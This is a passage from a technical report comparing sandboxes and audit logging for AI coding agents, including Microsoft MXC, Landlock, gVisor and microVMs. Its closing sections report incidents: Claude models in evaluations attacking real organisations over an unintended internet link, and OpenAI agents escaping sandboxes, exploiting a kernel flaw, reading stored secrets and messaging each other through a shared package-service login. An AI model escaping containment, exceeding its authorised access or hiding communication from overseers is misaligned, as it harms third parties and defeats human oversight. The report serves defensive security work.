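Microsoft presented a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) on June 2, 2026. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes MXC as one policy model for several kinds of isolation. A developer states which files and network destinations a command needs, and MXC turns this into settings for the chosen isolation mechanism. Microsoft offered process isolation for quick commands, such as those a coding agent runs, and session isolation for long-running work or work that needs its own desktop. It planned to add microVMs and Linux containers.

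Process isolation rests on AppContainer. Holmwood found that MXC chooses the strongest of three versions that the machine supports.

| Version | What enforces the file rules | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| BaseContainer | The experimental function described above | Not every machine has it working |
| AppContainer with a file broker | A Windows component that checks the sandbox's file access | Standard builds of MXC leave it out |
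| AppContainer with ACLs | Entries for the package SID on the host's own files | MXC has to remove the entries afterwards |

The last version has the same untidy effect as Codex's ACLs. MXC records each change so it can undo any that remain after a crash.

It is hard to tell in advance which version a machine supports. According to the documentation of Crabbox, a tool that can run commands through MXC, MXC 0.6.1 detected BaseContainer on standard Azure images of Windows 11, but commands failed because the feature was switched off. Crabbox therefore starts a harmless test sandbox before relying on the machine, much as Codex tests bubblewrap.

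MXC also addresses Wiesen's objection that AppContainer requires everything to be specified up front. A sample in the project's README calls a helper that finds the developer's installed tools and adds their folders to the read-only list. For anything else, MXC has an audit mode that runs a trusted program, records what it accesses and writes a matching policy. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) warns that this mode switches the sandbox off. If Ana used audit mode on an `npm install` that included a malicious package, the package would run unconfined, and the new policy might permit whatever it had done.

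#### Session isolation

Session isolation runs the agent under a separate user account, as Codex's final design does, but Windows creates and manages the account. The agent therefore starts without access to Ana's profile, saved secrets or login. Microsoft also uses the account to distinguish the agent's actions from hers.

Ana has to share each folder that the agent needs. In the June code, sharing a folder gave the agent everything below it, so without a filter, sharing `C:\` would have given it the whole drive. Microsoft's developers had added what they called an emergency filter, which drops requests for drive roots and the main system folders. It compares the text of paths, and the developers list ways around it in a code comment, including symbolic links and old-style short names such as `PROGRA~1`. They wanted to fix the problem in Windows and then delete the filter. Holmwood could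 not determine how many rights the agent's account has, because Microsoft had not yet released the Windows component that creates the account.

#### MXC on other systems

MXC uses bubblewrap by default on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. A developer can write one policy for all three systems, but each mechanism keeps its own limits. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on the project by dsebastien, reports that the macOS version rejects rules for individual host names and addresses. Microsoft suggests leaving such rules to a proxy. An agent maker who uses MXC on macOS still depends on Apple's unsupported profile language.

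### What Microsoft had shipped by December 2026

Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on October 7, 2026, with libraries for Rust, .NET and Node.js. In its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, it promised that controls for company administrators would follow "soon".

| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Process isolation on Windows | Stable, on Windows 11 24H2 and later |
| Session isolation | Among MXC's current options, after an experimental stage in June |
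| Linux containers | Among MXC's current options, after an experimental stage in June |
| MicroVMs | Experimental |
| Policies set through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices | Announced |

The Linux containers run in Windows Subsystem for Linux. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had finished that feature a week earlier and that companies can already use Intune to switch it off or restrict where its images come from. According to *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), similar Intune controls for MXC's process containers were still to come.

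GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, is the most prominent user of MXC. GitHub (2026) says in *Local sandboxing for GitHub Copilot now generally available* that the sandbox works in Copilot's command-line tool, its desktop app and some sessions of the editor VS Code. It can cover shell commands and, unlike the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, local add-on tools. A company can require the sandbox and set limits that its developers cannot loosen.

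The GitHub Copilot app's sandbox is off by default, and the user switches it on for each project (GitHub, 2026, *Local sandboxing in the GitHub Copilot app*). If Windows cannot enforce the policy, the sandboxed shell stops with an error. This makes Copilot safer than Claude Code's default once the user has turned the sandbox on, but many users probably never will.

The open-source agent OpenClaw and NVIDIA's OpenShell, a package for running agents safely, also use MXC on Windows. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* has demonstrations from other companies, including Perplexity and Replit. In one, Simular's agent uses MXC to keep its shell commands from writing outside a single folder.

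It is less clear whether OpenAI uses MXC. Wiesen said in Microsoft's June announcement that MXC allowed OpenAI "to explore new patterns" for running code. In October a Hacker News commenter wrote that Codex already used MXC on Windows, but dsebastien could not confirm this from the code or the documentation. Wiesen's design, which uses separate user accounts, remains the best documented.

Some of MXC's early gaps have closed. In June, its Windows version could not block a folder inside a permitted one or filter traffic by host. By October, it could block the inner folder, using temporary ACL entries where necessary, so Ana could allow her home folder and still exclude `.ssh`.

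MXC's size is a bigger worry because it makes the code hard for an outsider to check. One Hacker News commenter counted about 350,000 lines of Rust, and another replied that at least half were comments or tests. Even a quarter of the 350,000 lines would be almost twenty times the size of bubblewrap. Another commenter claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no evidence.

### What Microsoft has committed to

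Microsoft is firmly committed to AppContainer. Its published criteria for security updates list AppContainer among the boundaries it intends to fix when they fail. Microsoft also documents AppContainer publicly and uses it to run the apps it designed for Windows 8 and later. Chrome and Edge run some of their processes in AppContainers too, so a change that broke AppContainer would affect most Windows users.

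Browsers are a poor guide to whether AppContainer suits agents. Chromium's developers put the code that needs confining in separate processes, which they wrote to work with very few rights. npm and Python were not designed to run with so few, so Microsoft can maintain AppContainer well for browsers without making it any easier to run a developer's tools inside one.

Win32 app isolation was Microsoft's earlier attempt to close this gap for ordinary desktop programs. Microsoft opened a public preview in 2023 and says the feature is designed to be the default isolation standard on Windows. Each developer has to package the program in a particular format and declare the capabilities it needs. A profiler helps by running the program with all access allowed and recording which permissions it would have lacked. Declaring capabilities in advance suits a photo editor, whose needs change only with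 a new version, but an agent chooses its tools while it runs, so its maker cannot write the full declaration beforehand. With MXC, the harness can supply a new policy each time it starts a command.

While MXC was in preview, Microsoft warned in the README that it expected the sandboxes to change, that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive, and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". This was consistent with Microsoft's description of AppContainer as a security boundary, because Windows would enforce the rules it received, but MXC might give it rules that were too permissive.

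Microsoft removed the warning on October 6, the day before the stable release. According to dsebastien, none of the isolation mechanisms changed at that point, and GitHub's documentation still describes Copilot's sandbox as a lighter form of isolation. He advises treating MXC as protection against accidents rather than determined attackers. His caution seems right for now, because removing a warning commits Microsoft to less than its promise to fix every AppContainer escape.

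Microsoft has committed to semantic versioning for MXC's stable 1.x series, so a program written for version 1.0 should keep working with later 1.x versions. But the Windows function beneath BaseContainer still had `Experimental_` in its name in October. If Microsoft changes that function, it can update MXC to match, while a harness that calls the function directly could break.

Microsoft has a reason to maintain MXC because Copilot depends on it, but the company has retired isolation features before, such as Application Guard. If Microsoft stopped maintaining it, MXC's open-source licence would let others continue the code that translates policies, but they could not take over BaseContainer or the component that creates agent accounts, because both are part of Windows.

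## What each mechanism records about an agent

An outsider can read MXC's source code, but not the Windows code that allows or refuses each file access. Other isolation primitives are also easier to check in some respects than in others, so it helps to ask separately whether an outsider can read the policy, whether they can inspect the code that enforces it, and whether enforcement leaves a usable record of what the agent did.

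### Reading the policy and the code

| Primitive | How to read the policy on a running process | Enforcing code |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | The harness's profile is plain text, but Apple documents no way to print the compiled copy in the kernel | Closed |
| seccomp | A debugger can extract the filter as bytecode | Open |
| Landlock | An administrator can trace the rules as the harness adds them | Open |
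| Namespaces | The kernel lists a process's mounts under `/proc` | Open |
| gVisor | The container's configuration holds the file and network rules | Open |
| Firecracker | The configuration file lists disks and devices, and the host's firewall holds the network rules | Open |
| AppContainer | Windows can print each file's ACL, but the rules are spread over many files | Closed |

A policy can be available and still hard to read. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a debugger has been able to dump a process's seccomp filters since Linux 4.4, but the reader then has to work out from BPF instructions which calls the filter refuses. Claude Code has a far more readable panel that displays its sandbox settings combined from all sources. However, the panel shows what the harness is configured to enforce, so a user still has to test what the kernel actually enforces.

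Apple publishes much of the macOS kernel's source code, including the hooks that Seatbelt uses, but not the extension that evaluates profiles. Anyone can check the profile that Anthropic's open-source runtime generates, but they have to infer how macOS interprets it from experiments and compiled code. When all the code is open, people can read it directly, though they may not do so. The TCP Fast Open hole was in Landlock's public source from its first TCP rules until a contributor repaired it in 2026.

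### Seatbelt violations in the unified log

When Seatbelt refuses an operation, macOS writes a line to its unified log, which collects messages from the whole system. A developer of the printing software PaperCut posted this one in Apple's forum in December 2025, shortened here:

```
papercut(5783) deny(1) file-write-data /Library/[...]/print-provider.log
```

The line gives the program, its process number, the operation and the path. A background service, `sandboxd`, may add a longer report. Apple's *Discovering and diagnosing App Sandbox violations* explains how to find these reports in the Console app and includes a full example. The example also contains the parent process, the process that macOS lists as responsible, the user ID, and a backtrace (the chain of function calls that led to the refusal).

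Even the full report can leave out the detail an investigator most wants, the server a process was trying to reach. In Apple's example, an app tried to make an outgoing connection without permission. The recorded target is `/private/var/run/mDNSResponder`, the socket of the service that looks up host names. The app got no further, so the report doesn't include its real destination. Under the example profile, a malicious package that looked up its attacker's server by name would leave the same kind of entry.

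Rules in a profile can change what Seatbelt logs. According to *Sandboxing on macOS*, the modifier `(with no-report)` stops macOS from logging a refusal, while `(with report)` on an `allow` rule makes it log a permitted operation. A harness could in principle use this to log every write in the project folder. But an npm installation would then produce thousands of entries, and the modifiers are part of a profile language that Apple doesn't support for outside developers.

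Seatbelt also doesn't send refusals to the harness. nono, a sandboxing tool for agents, recovers them from the unified log on a best-effort basis, according to a comment in its source code. Anthropic's runtime monitors the log too. vx, a task runner built on that runtime, marks a task as failed if the log contains any violation, even if the program ignored the error and finished (*src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts*).

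### What seccomp leaves out

Agents' seccomp filters mostly refuse a system call by returning an error, which the kernel doesn't log by default. According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel logs an error result if the filter requested logging and the administrator's list of loggable results includes errors, or if the administrator is already auditing that process. It logs a killed process unless the administrator has removed that result from the list. It never logs a call that the filter simply allowed.

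Seccomp's "log" result, which lets a call run and records it, comes closest to recording normal activity. Linux kernel documentation recommends it to developers who want to learn which calls their program needs. The records would be a poor history of an agent's work because they contain the call's number but no file name.

A supervisor that receives calls through user notification can keep a better record, and it needs no administrator rights. In Sandlock, the harness supplies a function that receives the call's name, the process and its parent, some details of network destinations, and the arguments of each new program. The function can return "audit", which lets the call through and flags it. Sandlock leaves file paths out of these events to avoid the pointer race, so the record is useful for following commands and connections but not for finding out which files a package read.

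### Reading a Landlock record

Since Linux 6.15, released in 2025, Landlock has recorded refusals in Linux's audit system, which many companies' security tools already read. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'landlock-6.15-rc1'* says the records are meant to show why the kernel refused a request and where the policy came from, without flooding the log.

Salaün documents a test in which a confined shell tries to overwrite `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of users. The refusal produces three records: one from Landlock, one about the system call and one with the command line. Their main fields are:

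| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `msg` | `1729738800.221:34` | The time, 03:00 UTC on October 24, 2024, and serial number 34, which ties the three records together |
| `domain` | `1a6fdc679` | Landlock's number for this sandbox |
| `blockers` | `fs.write_file` | The missing right, here writing to a file |
| `path`, `dev`, `ino` | `/etc/passwd`, `vda2`, `143821` | The file, the disk it is on, and its number on that disk |
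| `arch`, `syscall` | `c000003e`, `257` | A 64-bit PC program and call 257, which is `openat` |
| `success`, `exit` | `no`, `-13` | The call failed with error 13, "permission denied" |
| `pid`, `ppid` | `289`, `272` | The process and its parent |
| `auid`, `uid` | `0`, `0` | The account that logged in and the account the process runs under, both the administrator here |
| `comm` | `sh` | The program's name |
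| `proctitle` | `7368002D63006563686F203E202F6574632F706173737764` | The command line in hexadecimal: `sh -c "echo > /etc/passwd"` |

This is enough to reconstruct the attempt, but a program can change its own name and command line, so those two fields are weak evidence if the program is hostile. Another record in the same log identifies the program that created the sandbox. When the sandbox ends, a final record gives the total number of refusals, including any that the log left out. In this test the total is 2, and the other refusal came when the shell tried to open its terminal, which isn't a sign of an attack.

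An agent's commands usually leave no such records. By default, Landlock logs the accesses it denies a process only until that process runs another program. A harness restricts a child process and then has it run npm, so the C code shown earlier for the example policy would log none of the accesses Landlock denies npm.

Salaün reasons that developers can predict what their own program will do, but not necessarily what other programs will do. Salaün (2025), in *[PATCH v7 19/28] samples/landlock* gives the example of a shell, which may start programs for which the sandbox's policy is unsuitable. A harness can keep logging enabled by setting the flag `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON`. Salaün deliberately gave administrators no setting that overrides the harness's choice, so a company whose agent harness doesn't set the flag cannot turn on these audit records itself.

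Salaün's changes for Linux 7.3 gave administrators trace events, which report refusals whether or not the harness asked for logging. In an example from *Landlock Trace Events* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel stops `cat` from reading `/etc/passwd`, and the event contains `logged=0`, meaning that the audit log would have missed it. The events can also cover permitted accesses by reporting each rule that matched. But these reports identify the folder that the rule covers, so if a rule allows reading the whole disk, a read of `/etc/passwd` appears as a match on `/`. These reports are also so frequent on a busy system that Salaün recommends them only for targeted debugging.

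The audit log and trace events both cover the whole machine, and reading them requires elevated privileges. Ana's harness runs without those privileges, so it cannot read the denials recorded for a sandbox it created. The audit system may also drop records without notice when its queue is full, a problem trace events avoid.

### Files that are not there

bubblewrap has no refusals to log. If a package tries to open Ana's SSH key, the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist, as it would for a misspelt name. vx's documentation acknowledges the resulting gap: Anthropic's runtime provides structured violations on macOS but none on Linux, and a tool that ignores the error and continues leaves no sign. vx's developers plan to add `strace`, a program that lists another program's system calls.

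A reviewer would still have to interpret a list of failed calls, because programs routinely look for files that don't exist. In an example trace from gVisor, the harmless command `echo 123` fails to open two optional copies of a system library. The reviewer needs a list of sensitive paths to find the attempt to open Ana's key among hundreds of such failures.

Landlock may fill a small part of the gap. According to Salaün's October 2026 documentation, version 12 will log refused attempts to create or join a namespace, or to use administrator powers. A program that looks for a file missing from its namespace will still get only an ordinary error.

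### gVisor's event stream

The Sentry handles the confined program's system calls, so it can report both successful and failed calls. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* says events are available for all system calls and for other important moments, such as the start of a container. The Sentry sends these events to a separate process outside the sandbox, which can serve many sandboxes. An operator has to enable this reporting by giving `runsc` a trace configuration.

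For `echo 123`, the stream begins with the container's identifier, the working folder and the command's arguments. Each file the program asks to open then produces two events, one with the path requested and one with the result. The Sentry can add context to each event, and *gVisor support*, documentation from the security vendor Upwind, lists options including the time, the process's name, its credentials and the container. gVisor (2022) reports that Falco, an open-source threat detector, can apply its rules to these events. If a malicious package read `login.js` in Ana's project, a trace with these options enabled would contain the program's name, the path and the time, even though the policy allowed the read.

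According to gVisor's protocol documentation, developers of monitoring programs should never trust the stream they receive from the Sentry, because an attacker may already control the Sentry. A package that took over the Sentry could send false events or none at all, but it could not delete events that had already left the sandbox. Each message carries a count of dropped messages, so the monitor can detect gaps under normal operation.

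### What the host sees of a microVM

Firecracker logs its own errors and warnings, and its changelog describes separate metrics, for example for the vsock device. An operator can use these to find a faulty or unusually busy machine. The host also handles the guest's disk blocks and network packets. But the guest's kernel handles `openat` calls, so the host has no record of which program opened which file.

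To get that information, an operator has to run a logging program inside the guest and send its records out, perhaps over vsock. A package that gained control of the guest's kernel could stop or falsify new records, but it couldn't change those already on the host. According to AWS's *Logging*, Lambda MicroVMs can either send logs to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, or have logging disabled.

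### AppContainer's learning mode

Windows administrators have had trouble finding out why an AppContainer blocked an action. In *Error reporting when an MSIX app tries to use an API*, TIMOTHY_MANGAN (2024) described repackaging older programs and finding nothing in the event logs when one lacked a capability it needed.

Microsoft's profiler for Win32 app isolation provides a kind of learning mode. According to Microsoft's *Application capability profiler (ACP)*, an administrator starts a trace, runs the program's usual tasks and stops the trace. The profiler then records every failed access attempt in `AccessAttemptRecords.csv` and suggests the capabilities to add. A separate viewer can show the function calls behind each attempt.

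The profiler is a preview tool for preparing an application. It is designed for installed packages, and a shell command such as `npm install` doesn't have one. It records activity only while a trace is running. For continuous records, an administrator can use Windows file auditing, which isn't specific to AppContainer. It can log successful and failed accesses to chosen folders, along with the account and program responsible.

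### Harm without a refusal

A log of refusals records only the actions that the system blocked. In the Cowork upload attack, the sandbox blocked nothing. Anthropic observes that when planted instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call, with no later sign of theft.

Actions outside the sandbox don't produce refusals either. If Claude read an SSH key with Claude Code's built-in Read tool, Seatbelt would log nothing. According to Anthropic's documentation, the same applies to hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points with the user's full access.

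An operator therefore needs at least three further sources: a process trace, the egress proxy's log, and the agent's transcript, which is the harness's record of the conversation and the tool requests. Suppose a malicious package runs during `npm install` under the example policy:

| What the package does | Refusal log | Process trace | Proxy log | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to read an SSH key | One entry, if the primitive logs refusals | The program and the path | Nothing | `npm install` and its output |
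| Weakens a password check in the project | Nothing | A write to that file | Nothing | `npm install` and its output |
| Publishes the project's files to the registry | Nothing | Reads of the files and a connection to the proxy | An unusually large upload to a permitted site | `npm install` and its output |

Most of the information here comes from the process trace. gVisor can produce one itself. On an ordinary Linux machine, an administrator can collect one with audit rules or eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. On macOS, a program can subscribe to Endpoint Security events. A full trace of an installation is large, so many operators will probably keep only program starts, connections and changes to sensitive files.

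A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can log destinations, times and amounts of data, but not which account a request used, which was the decisive fact in the Cowork attack. Anthropic says its servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's, so it put the new proxy inside the virtual machine, where it can compare requests against the session's own token.

The transcript is the best evidence of why an agent acted. In the February phishing test, it would have contained the instruction to read the credentials and send them out. Some network refusals also appear in the transcript, because Claude Code adds the name of a blocked host to the command's result. The harness should store the transcript where sandboxed commands cannot write, so that the agent cannot alter it. It should also record each command's process number and start time, so that an investigator can match a line in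 the transcript to entries in the trace.

Evidence of an attack can be dangerous to agents that read it. After the phishing test, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent read the prompt. A company that has an agent search its security logs runs the same risk, because those logs may contain an attacker's instructions word for word.

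### Isolation that hides the agent

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor processes, files and connections, and to alert a security team to suspicious behaviour. It can monitor commands run under Seatbelt or bubblewrap much as it monitors any other process, because they run on the host's kernel.

Claude Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears in a company's EDR software as a single hypervisor process. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why the software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic answered that the isolation that contained Claude also kept the monitoring software out. If a malicious package searched the user's shared folder for passwords, the security team might see heavy disk activity by the hypervisor, but not the program responsible.

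Anthropic's remedy lets administrators fetch event logs in OTLP, a standard format for monitoring data. Anthropic acknowledges that this differs from live monitoring, because administrators retrieve the logs after the events. The logs may satisfy an auditor who needs a history, but a security team can't use them to stop an upload in progress. Anthropic advises other developers to plan early for this conversation with customers.

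Anthropic's engineers had the same problem with Cowork's local add-on tools, which they found harder to audit inside the virtual machine. This was one reason they moved the tools to the host, where a company's EDR software can watch them but the virtual machine no longer contains them.

Stronger isolation need not always hide the program, since gVisor's Sentry can report the calls it answers.

### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

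Even a complete record may not show who acted. The user ID in Apple's sample report is 501, the number macOS gives a Mac's first user. If Ana ran an agent on her Mac, its commands and her own would both carry that number. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to follow parent processes back to the harness, which doesn't work if a command gets a system service such as launchd to open an application.

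Session isolation in Microsoft Execution Containers gives the agent its own account. According to Microsoft, this can be a local account or one from Entra, its identity service for companies, and Windows attributes all activity in the container to that account. A security team could then search for everything one agent did without filtering out the user's work. Process isolation, which GitHub Copilot's command-line tool uses, doesn't create a separate account, so a log that lists only the account would show the agent's actions under the user's account.

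OpenAI gave Codex separate Windows accounts mainly so that the firewall could block one of them, but the accounts also make Codex's activity easier to identify in logs. Two Codex sessions that share an account would still be hard to tell apart.

An account shows which agent acted, but not who led it to act. In the phishing test, a record under Claude's name would have been accurate, but it would not have identified the researcher who wrote the instructions or the colleague who pasted them. To identify these people, investigators would need the transcript and probably the original email.

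In Cowork, Anthropic can revoke a session's token without logging the user out. Its engineers have not settled whether an agent should have its own full identity or act as an extension of the user, and they suggest the answer may combine the two.

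## Measured weaknesses: attack surface, late patches and configuration

To find weaknesses before a sandbox fails, Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured five products that run AI-written code. They ran the tests in May 2026 on one physical Linux server, with each product's default settings. They assumed a single operator running hostile code on their own machine, so they left out attacks between customers and leaks through the processor.

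Three of the five products use microVMs. Arrakis is built on the Cloud Hypervisor engine, E2B on Firecracker and Microsandbox on libkrun. The fourth is gVisor. The fifth, Daytona, uses ordinary containers started with runc, the runtime Docker also uses.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured six things: how much of the host kernel a product exposes, what it reveals about the host, which extra protections an operator can add, how many of its flaws are public, how quickly patches are released, and whether anyone publicly fuzzes the engine.

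### How much of the host is exposed

For the first measurement, they ran two jobs a hundred times each and counted the distinct system calls each engine made to the host kernel. The light job ran `echo`, and the heavy one loaded two Python data libraries. They also read each engine's seccomp filter, which limits the host calls it can make. Finally, they tested whether a program inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had used.

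| Product and engine | Different host calls, light and heavy job | Host calls permitted | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Flaws published in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 5 and 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, contents not read | 12 | 2 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | 13 and 13 | 55 | 7 | 2 |
| Microsandbox (libkrun) | 22 and 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | 33 and 41 | 84 | 5 | 3 |
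| Daytona (runc) | 57 and 62 | No filter | 11 | 4 |

gVisor made more kinds of host call than any microVM but exposed the fewest risky features. The results differ because one count was taken outside the sandbox and the other inside. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles a program's system calls, so most of them never appear on the host. gVisor's Sentry also answers the program's calls, but it is an ordinary process and often needs the host's help. On the heavy job it made 1.3 million host calls in total, against about 17,000 for Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that this gap reflects where they attached the trace and is not a security finding.

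gVisor offers fewer kernel features to the programs inside it because its developers have reimplemented only part of Linux. When the test program tried to use io_uring, for example, the Sentry returned an error indicating that the system call did not exist. A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, which usually includes such features.

The risk a feature count implies depends on which kernel the features belong to. Microsandbox and Daytona both scored 11, but a program in Microsandbox mostly reaches features of its own guest kernel. If it exploits one, it still has to break out of the virtual machine. In Daytona the same features belong to the host's kernel, so one successful exploit could be enough to escape the sandbox.

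Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute E2B's low score to Firecracker's strict filter. That explanation is doubtful, because the filter restricts the system calls Firecracker makes to the host, not those a guest program makes to the guest kernel. A more likely reason is that E2B builds minimal guest kernels that leave out parts agents don't need.

Arrakis has a more serious problem. An ordinary program in its guest could open `/dev/kvm`, the device for creating virtual machines, and three harmless queries confirmed that the device worked. A hostile package could use it to start its own virtual machines and reach more of the host's hypervisor code. Arrakis allows this access by default, although Cloud Hypervisor does not require it.

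A small attack surface also doesn't guarantee that the remaining code is sound. Firecracker had the shortest list of permitted system calls, yet both of its 2026 flaws could let an attacker affect the host. The flaws were in Firecracker's own code, and filtering its system calls cannot fix them.

### One setting in Daytona

Andronchik and Lokhmakov next ran 28 checks for information about the host. E2B and Microsandbox revealed nothing that identified it. Arrakis revealed the processor's model, and gVisor revealed the machine's total memory and product name. Daytona failed ten checks and revealed the serial numbers of the server's disks, which would let a hostile program recognise the machine later.

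Daytona also did worst on seven extra Linux protections, such as seccomp filters and limits on the number of processes. An operator could not add five of them without changing Daytona's source code. Four were blocked because Daytona starts every container in privileged mode, a Docker setting that turns off most of the usual restrictions, including Docker's default seccomp filter. The microVM products blocked none of the seven, and gVisor blocked one, AppArmor, by silently discarding the setting. Andronchik and Lokhmakov mostly inferred from source code that an operator could add the missing protections, and they did not check that each product would still work afterwards.

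Daytona's results therefore come from an unusually exposed container. Because runc supports all seven protections when a product enables them, part of the gap between Daytona and the others comes from one line in Daytona's code. Changing that line would not remove the shared kernel, but a default Docker container, which the study did not include, would probably have scored better than 11 out of 14.

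### Published flaws and the search for them

All four of runc's flaws between May 2024 and May 2026 could let a program escape to the host. Of gVisor's three, none allowed an escape, two leaked information, and one affected only the inside of the sandbox. Differences between two, three and four flaws are too small to support a ranking, but the pattern for runc also holds over its longer history, in which 13 of its 16 published flaws could allow an escape.

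The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years. Most are unrelated to sandboxes, but those an ordinary program can trigger threaten a container directly.

libkrun's zero is the hardest number to interpret. This is the engine that Andronchik and Lokhmakov declined to rank, because perhaps nobody has looked hard for its flaws.

Public fuzzing varies in a way that doesn't follow the strength of the isolation:

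| Engine | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|
| gVisor | Continuous, with results on a public page |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 18 fuzzing programs, which the project compiles but does not run |
| runc | Two programs that cover a narrow part of the code |
| Firecracker | None, only a build option for people who bring their own fuzzer |
| libkrun | None |

A fuzzer has to be run, not just compiled, to find flaws. In May 2026 Cloud Hypervisor's developers fixed a serious flaw in their virtual disk code. One of the 18 fuzzing programs already covered that code, but a member of the Qubes OS security team found the flaw in a manual audit. Amazon very likely fuzzes Firecracker internally, but outsiders cannot check how much.

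The study did not test Seatbelt, Landlock, AppContainer or bubblewrap, the mechanisms that confine most agents on developers' own machines. There is no comparable count of reachable features for them, and this lack of measurements is no better evidence of safety than libkrun's lack of published flaws.

### Quick repairs, slow products

The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released a patch on the day they announced the flaw in 23 of 24 cases. In the other case, the patch took 26 days. The same-day releases are mostly a result of coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw keeps it secret until a patch is ready. They show that this procedure worked, but not how long the developers needed to fix each flaw.

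gVisor's developers repair first and announce later. For four recent flaws, they released the repair between 165 and 458 days before the flaw became public. Anyone who installed new releases was safe long before attackers could read about the problem. But anyone who stayed on an old release had no public warning for all that time.

Some products were slow to adopt these patches. Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025 and was 471 days and 12 releases behind. It lacked two patches for serious flaws, one 90 days old and the other a week old. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had released both, but nobody had updated the version number in Arrakis's installation script.

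Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that the default Firecracker build in the self-hosted version of E2B had not changed for 399 days, counting from April 17, 2025. That figure cannot be right, because the build is based on Firecracker 1.14.1, and version 1.14 came out only in December 2025. If the year should be 2026, the default was about five weeks old. It still lacked a repair that Firecracker's developers had released 44 days earlier for the flaw Anthropic found. That flaw is in an optional feature, so a customer's exposure also depends on whether E2B turns it on. Outsiders cannot see which version E2B runs on its own cloud.

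The other three products were reasonably current. Microsandbox updated its engine every one to three months. gVisor is itself the product, so its users don't have to wait for a second company to pass on patches.

Daytona's exposure to three runc flaws from November 2025 can depend on how runc is installed. Ubuntu declined to add the repairs to its standard runc package, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov first concluded that Daytona would never receive them. They then found that Daytona's own instructions install runc through Docker, whose copy had the repairs. An operator who used Ubuntu's package instead could therefore have all three flaws while running the same versions of Daytona and Ubuntu as an operator who has none.

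Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that a product's choice of version matters far more than the speed of the engine's developers. They are probably right about which matters more, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. The near-zero delays result from the disclosure procedure. Because the E2B date is in doubt, only Arrakis clearly went more than a year without an update.

### A permitted address and an open network

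Failures in real use also involved components other than the isolation primitives. Anthropic found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors dependable, but its own proxy let the Cowork upload through.

The mistake was in the proxy's rule, which the proxy had applied correctly. No kernel, however well separated, could have distinguished the attacker's account from the user's, because both were at the same address.

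In 2026, a simpler mistake had worse results. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into fictional companies inside a closed network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, it reached several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, 15 outside systems ran a harmful package that Claude had published.

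Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the time it published its findings, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The first review missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

None of these incidents required breaking a sandbox. Anthropic says they would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Attempting one connection from inside each environment before the tests began, like the probe that OpenParallax's documentation describes, would have exposed the error.

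With the network open, only Claude's own judgement could prevent harm, and that judgement was unreliable. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it took a harsher view, after finding that its models had explained away evidence that the targets were real. When researchers replayed Claude Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

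Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Testers had given Claude internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. They had granted the access deliberately, but it was much broader than was safe for the task.

### OpenAI's package service

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder test of the idea that configuration matters most, because OpenAI had closed the network. According to OpenAI (2026), its test sandboxes had no direct internet access, and agents could install software only through an OpenAI-hosted package service, which worked much like the egress proxy in the example policy.

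The package service became the agents' main route to the internet. OpenAI explains in its technical report that they found and exploited previously unknown flaws in the service. On July 9 an agent had already escaped its sandbox and gained administrator rights in the surrounding virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to connect directly. It then connected through the package service, which was exempt from those controls.

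OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the service, and from May they used it to leave one another messages without needing to exploit a flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw signs of this in late May, but that the people who handled a July outage of the service did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and agents soon found new ways to communicate and get online.

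The choice of isolation primitive also mattered on July 19. Agents noticed that a machine in OpenAI's research environment ran a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. They used the flaw to escape one of the package service's containers and take control of the host machine, then moved into connected systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

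A late patch and the shared kernel both made that step possible. If the package service had run in a microVM, the agents would have needed another flaw to reach the host.

### Configuration against the choice of primitive

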